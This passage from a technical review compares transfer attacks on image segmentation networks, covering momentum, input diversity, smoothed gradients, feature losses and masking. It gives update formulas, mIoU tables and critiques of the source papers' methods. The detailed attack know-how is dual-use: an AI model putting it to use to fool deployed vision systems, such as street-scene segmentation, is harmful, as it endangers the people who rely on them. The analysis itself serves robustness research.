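| DI (random resizing) | 6.41 | 35.25 | 37.34 |
| TI (smoothed gradient) | 18.28 | 69.60 | 36.80 |
| FSPGD (feature loss) | 3.39 | 16.84 | 19.81 |

NI was as strong as PGD on the source but left DeepLabV3's score 21 points lower than PGD did. DI and FSPGD beat PGD on all three models. Even one attack that beats PGD both on the source and in transfer shows that greater white-box strength doesn't have to reduce transferability.

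Even the best attacks show some trade-off between strength on the source and transfer. CosPGD lowered the source model's score about 1.5 points more than FSPGD did on the same source, but left DeepLabV3's score more than 47 points higher. In the first version of the paper, FSPGD was slightly weaker than PGD on the two ResNet-101 sources on Cityscapes (2.16 against 1.89, and 2.32 against 2.18), but it reduced the ResNet-50 targets' scores to about 3 or less, from between 12 and 19 under PGD.

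The FCN column is less reliable than the others. *FSPGD* also tested DAG, which took 14 to 17 points off each ResNet model, whether or not that model was the source. An attack that follows the source's gradients should hurt the source most, so this run of DAG probably did little more than add noise. It still took 21 points off the FCN, which suggests this copy of the FCN is sensitive to almost any disturbance.

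### Steadier steps

PGD uses only the current gradient. If the gradient for a colour value keeps changing sign, PGD moves the value back and forth and leaves much of the budget unused. The momentum method (MI) keeps a running total of past gradients instead:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and moves each colour value by α in the direction of the sign of gₜ₊₁. The factor μ sets how much of the past to keep, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values. A direction that persists over several steps then outweighs a brief reversal.

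Nesterov steps (NI) compute the gradient at xₜ + αμgₜ, roughly where momentum is about to move the image. This look-ahead is tiny in the formula that He and colleagues give. Their VOC images have 513 × 513 × 3 = 789,507 colour values, and dividing the gradient by ‖∇L‖₁ makes its absolute values add up to 1. Even after ten steps with μ = 1, the look-ahead would move a typical colour value by about α/79,000. The look-ahead would be much larger in an implementation that divides by the average absolute value.

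When Jia and colleagues ran MI and NI from a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the two attacks' scores differed by less than half a point on the source and on each of six other models. Momentum itself therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the gain. He and colleagues found that NI lowered the target's mIoU further than PGD did in all 12 source-target pairs, by 14.7 points on average. On the sources, the two attacks were within 1 point of each other.

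### Random sizes and smoothed gradients

In some iterations, DI resizes the image to a random size, pads it with zeros and computes the gradient through these changes, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. The update printed by He and colleagues transforms the image but not its labels. That is correct for a classifier, but a segmentation attack has to move the labels along with the pixels. DI beat PGD on the target model in all 12 of their source-target pairs, by 9.1 points on average, and was usually slightly weaker on the source model.

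TI aims for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Instead of attacking many shifted copies, it smooths the gradient with a Gaussian kernel W:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇L) ).

Neighbouring colour values then tend to move in the same direction, which makes the perturbation coarser.

TI's transfer results are inconsistent across studies. It transferred far worse than PGD between the ResNet models in *FSPGD*, about as well as PGD in the tests by Jia and colleagues, and better in 10 of the 12 pairs tested by He and colleagues. Different kernels could explain this, since a wide kernel removes more of the fine detail that an attack may need near object boundaries. He and colleagues regard the fixed kernel as TI's main limitation, but none of these tests varied the kernel.

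Dynamic scaling, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2021, resizes the image and its labels together in every iteration, by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The attack runs for 1,000 iterations. The table compares it with the same attack at a fixed size, using the VOC models.

| Source → target | Source, fixed size | Source, dynamic | Target, fixed size | Target, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
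| FCN-VGG16 → DeepLabV3-ResNet50 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 31.95 | 9.69 |
| FCN-VGG16 → DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 41.19 | 23.70 |
| PSPNet-ResNet50 → DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | 5.09 | 2.07 | 38.98 | 18.57 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet50 → PSPNet-ResNet101 | 3.14 | 2.15 | 22.01 | 12.32 |

Dynamic scaling improved both scores in every row. With the FCN as the source, the attacks with and without scaling both ran for 1,000 iterations, so the drop from 31.95 to 9.69 is a fair measure of the effect of scaling.

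With the ResNet sources, the fixed-size attack stopped after five iterations, the number that worked best on the targets. An outside attacker couldn't have known that number, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gain in transfer. But it may overstate the gain on the source, because five iterations give the fixed-size attack little time to lower the source model's score.

Scaling also removed the decline in transfer over long runs. Transfer from a ResNet source kept improving up to 10,000 iterations. Long runs require more computation, but Gu and colleagues report good transfer after 200 iterations. Against adversarially trained targets, dynamic scaling gained less than 2 points over the fixed-size attack.

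### Extra weight for pixels that have already moved far

TranSegPGD, the attack by Jia and colleagues, keeps PGD's steps and changes how much each pixel counts. Its first stage gives more weight to pixels that the source still labels correctly, as SegPGD does. The second stage measures how far the prediction for each pixel has moved from the prediction on the clean image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

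Dᵢ = Σₖ pᵢₖ · log(pᵢₖ / qᵢₖ).

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of class k at pixel i in the attacked image, and qᵢₖ is the same probability in the clean image. Pixels whose Dᵢ is above the image's average get more weight. The idea is that other models are also more likely to misclassify pixels whose predictions are far from the clean ones.

SegPGD starts by ignoring pixels that are already misclassified, while this second stage can push them further. Used alone, the second stage was weaker than the first on the source (3.93 mIoU against 2.80) but lowered mIoU more on DeepLabV3-ResNet101 (37.22 against 38.03). This somewhat supports the idea that confident errors transfer better, though the difference is under 1 point. With both stages, mIoU fell to 1.55 on the source and 36.74 on the target.

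TranSegPGD beat PGD on the source and on every target with a different backbone, where its average gain was 2.2 points. Changing the pixel weights helped less than momentum (MI) did. Against DeepLabV3-ResNet101, MI alone reached 32.63, and MI with the two-stage weights reached 28.61.

Anyone reproducing the attack has to work out when the second stage starts. The printed algorithm keeps the first-stage weights as long as any pixel is misclassified, which is almost always the case, but the text implies that the weights change once every pixel is misclassified.

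### A loss on features

FSPGD's two feature losses are both similarities that the attack tries to lower, measured at a middle layer of the source's backbone. Write fₓ(i) for the vector of activations at position i in the clean image, and fₐ(i) for the same vector in the attacked image. The first loss is their average cosine similarity:

L_ex = (1/N) · Σᵢ cos( fₓ(i), fₐ(i) ).

The second loss, L_in, compares pairs of positions within the attacked image. It selects every pair whose clean features have a cosine similarity above 0.5, on the assumption that the two positions belong to similar objects, and averages the similarity of those pairs' attacked features. Even a small 32 × 32 feature map has about a million pairs.

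The attack combines the two losses as

L = λₜ · L_ex + (1 − λₜ) · L_in, with λₜ = t/T.

It starts with relations between objects and gradually shifts towards the comparison with the clean image.

The update printed in *FSPGD* has the wrong sign. It adds α · sign(∇L), which raises L, but the attack needs to lower it. The random start makes the features slightly different from the clean ones, and the printed update would make them more similar again. That could hardly bring the source model down to 3.39, so the experiments almost certainly used the opposite sign. An implementation based on the paper would need to subtract the step.

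The gain from L_in also depends on the similarity threshold. The table gives results for the PSPNet-ResNet50 source, with the threshold written as the cosine of an angle.

| Threshold | Source | PSPNet-ResNet101 | DeepLabV3-ResNet101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_ex alone | 3.37 | 24.81 | 18.13 | 20.01 |
| cos 30° = 0.87 | 3.37 | 28.49 | 22.05 | 21.39 |
| cos 45° = 0.71 | 3.40 | 24.53 | 17.92 | 20.44 |
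| cos 60° = 0.5 | 3.39 | 22.24 | 16.84 | 19.81 |
| cos 90° = 0 | 3.87 | 43.03 | 37.51 | 27.49 |

Adding L_in helped on all three targets only with the 60° threshold. The source's score barely changed across the first four rows, so an attacker who could see only the source would have had little reason to choose 60°. The researchers chose it because it gave the lowest average mIoU in tests that included the targets, and they chose the layer the same way.

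This tuning makes FSPGD's exact scores optimistic. An attacker could avoid this by choosing the settings on a second accessible model and testing them on a third. The tuning doesn't explain FSPGD's lead over PGD, though, because L_ex alone needs no threshold, and on a ResNet-50 source every layer from 3_1 to 3_5 gave far better transfer than PGD.

### Showing the model only fragments

SegTrans, proposed by Song and colleagues in 2025, hides most of the image while it computes the gradient. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one 32 × 32 square at a random place in each, and sets everything else to zero. Each iteration uses five such masked copies and sums their cross-entropy losses:

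Σⱼ CE( f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y ), for j = 1, …, 5.

The mask mⱼ is 1 inside the squares and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The model receives only fragments of the image, so it can't use most of the surrounding scene to correct its mistakes. The perturbation therefore has to disturb local features, and new masks keep it from depending on a few regions that happen to influence the source model most.

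With a PSPNet-ResNet50 source on VOC, SegTrans lowered the source model's score to 5.18 and the score of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone to 17.53. PGD lowered the same target's score only to 36.60, so SegTrans transferred better to this model. The two attacks can't be compared on source strength because there is no source score for PGD.

SegTrans's reported speed doesn't fit its description. Its five masked copies need five forward and backward passes per iteration, yet it processed 1.93 VOC images per second, compared with 2.36 for PGD. Either something other than these passes took most of the time, or the two attacks ran with different numbers of passes.

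The masks are also too small for full-size Cityscapes images. The sixteen squares in each mask cover 16,384 pixels, or 0.8% of a 2048 × 1024 image, so five masks in each of ten iterations could cover at most 39% of the image. The attack can't change a pixel that no mask has shown, so at ε = 8/255 the typical (root mean square) change could be at most 5 levels, but the reported image quality implies about 7.5. The experiments may have used smaller images or more masks.

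### Several source models at once

An attack can also use several source models. The made-up example with three colour values shows why this could help. The first source has the gradient (4, 1, 1) and the target has (2, −1, −1), so a sign step on the source has no effect on the target. Suppose a second source has the gradient (−1, −2, −2), so that a sign step on it alone also has no effect on the target. But the two source gradients add up to (3, −1, −1), and a sign step along this sum is the target's own best step.

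The result depends on the scale of each gradient. If the second source's gradient were a tenth as large, the sum would be (3.9, 0.8, 0.8), and the first source would determine every sign. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) found that normalizing the weights of the individual models is critical to the success of ensemble attacks. The paper's method, EBAD, can also adjust the weights to the model under attack, which improved the results further.

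Adjusting the weights to the target requires some feedback from it, so this version of EBAD assumes more access than a pure transfer attack. Song and colleagues describe EBAD as working without access to the target. In their tests, it lowered the targets' mIoU by an average of 13.2 points more than PGD did, but processed fewer than half as many images per second. EBAD also had an advantage over the other attacks in this comparison because it draws on more than one source model.

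### Better directions or larger changes?

Two attacks with the same ε can change an image by very different amounts. Song and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 decibels for SegTrans, 32 for MI and 38 for PGD. The table shows the typical change to a colour value, calculated from these averages, and the average drop in the target's mIoU over their 12 source-target pairs.

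| Attack | Typical change, in levels | Average drop in target mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3 | 29.8 |
| TranSegPGD | 3.3 | 32.4 |
| Dynamic scaling | 3.2 | 37.0 |
| EBAD | 3.3 | 43.0 |
| MI | 6.3 | 41.8 |
| SegTrans | 7.6 | 51.6 |

MI and SegTrans change the image about twice as much as PGD, so some of their advantage may come from using more of the budget. This can't explain why dynamic scaling and EBAD transferred better than PGD, because their changes were practically the same size as PGD's. Dynamic scaling leads PGD by 7.2 points, or by 8.8 without the three scores that duplicate another attack's.

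A test of SegTrans with half the budget helps separate the two effects. At ε = 4/255, its typical change can't exceed 4 levels, which is close to PGD's 3.3. On VOC, with DeepLabV3+ as the target and three ResNet-50 sources, it still lowered mIoU by more than 48 points on average. With the full budget of 8/255, the average drops on the same three source-target pairs were 37.7 points for PGD, 47.4 for EBAD and 60.7 for SegTrans.

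Halving the budget reduced SegTrans's lead over PGD from 23 points to about 11, and its lead over EBAD from 13 points to about 1. SegTrans seems to find better directions than PGD, but most of its advantage over EBAD appears to come from making larger changes to the image.

The 2023 tests by He and colleagues allow a similar check. The source model is a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC. The attack in the last row combines NI, DI and TI.

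| Attack | Typical change, in levels | Source | DeepLabV3+-ResNet101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.9 | 34.00 | 51.34 | 46.28 |
| PGD | 2.6 | 9.38 | 42.32 | 56.81 |
| DI | 2.6 | 9.50 | 29.29 | 50.35 |
| NI | 5.8 | 8.61 | 26.10 | 42.46 |
| NI + DI + TI | 5.8 | 8.33 | 20.05 | 31.00 |

DI lowered DeepLabV3+'s score by 13 points more than PGD did, without changing the image more. Adding DI and TI to NI also improved transfer in this pair, and in 9 of the 12 pairs overall, with changes of the same size. Adding them made no real difference when the FCN was the source. A larger perturbation isn't enough by itself, since FGSM made the largest changes in the table, yet NI beat it on the target in all 12 pairs.

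NI's lead over PGD is harder to interpret because NI changed the image more than twice as much. A test that takes little compute would be to enlarge every change in PGD's finished perturbation to the full ε, keeping its sign. If these images transferred as well as NI's, that would suggest momentum helps mainly by making the changes larger.

Whether the extra change counts against an attack depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker may change every colour value by up to ε and has no reason to change it less, so a tester measuring a target's vulnerability should let each attack use the full budget. A researcher who claims that an attack works because it disrupts context or shared features should compare attacks at equal perturbation sizes. Equal sizes also matter if the images have to look unchanged to people.

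*FSPGD* doesn't report image quality, but the gap it reports between FSPGD and PGD is probably too large for perturbation size to explain. Its PGD runs started from random noise with a typical change of 4.6 levels, and no attack could exceed 8, so FSPGD's changes were probably at most 1.7 times as large as PGD's. FSPGD lowered DeepLabV3-ResNet101's mIoU by 66 points, 2.8 times PGD's 23.5. This argument is rough, since mIoU needn't fall in proportion to perturbation size.

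### Do different groups find the same gains?

Several of these attacks appear in more than one paper, usually as baselines. The table gives the average change in the target's mIoU compared with PGD, so a negative number means the attack transfers better than PGD. Each average covers 2 to 12 source-target pairs, and the models and datasets differ between averages.

| Attack | *FSPGD* | He and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
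|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI or NI | −21.0 | −14.7 | −6.6 | −12.0 |
| DI | −23.6 | −9.1 | not tested | not tested |
| TI | +10.0 | −3.4 | −0.2 | not tested |
| Dynamic scaling | not tested | not tested | not tested | −7.2 |
| TranSegPGD | not tested | not tested | −2.2 | −2.6 |

All four groups found a clear gain from momentum, and both groups that tried DI also found a clear gain from it. These are the best-supported improvements, although their size varies by a factor of about three. TranSegPGD's small average gain was nearly the same in another group's test as in its own paper.

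Dynamic scaling gained less in Song and colleagues' tests than in its original tests, where it lowered the scores of targets with a different backbone by about 17 points more than the fixed-size attack did. Song and colleagues used the same attack parameters for all methods, and their default is 10 iterations. Dynamic scaling was designed for hundreds of iterations, so their tests were probably a poor measure of what it can do.

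The scores for FSPGD and SegTrans come from the papers that introduced them, and neither paper tests the other's attack. Both papers used a PSPNet-ResNet50 source on VOC, and both attacks reduced a DeepLab model with a ResNet-101 backbone to about 17 mIoU. However, PGD left that target at 59.41 in the FSPGD paper and 36.60 in the SegTrans paper, so FSPGD lowered mIoU by about 43 points more than PGD, while SegTrans lowered it by 19 more. The similar final scores therefore don't show that the two attacks are equally good. A fair ranking would need both attacks to be run on the same trained models, with the same number of gradient computations and the same perturbation size.
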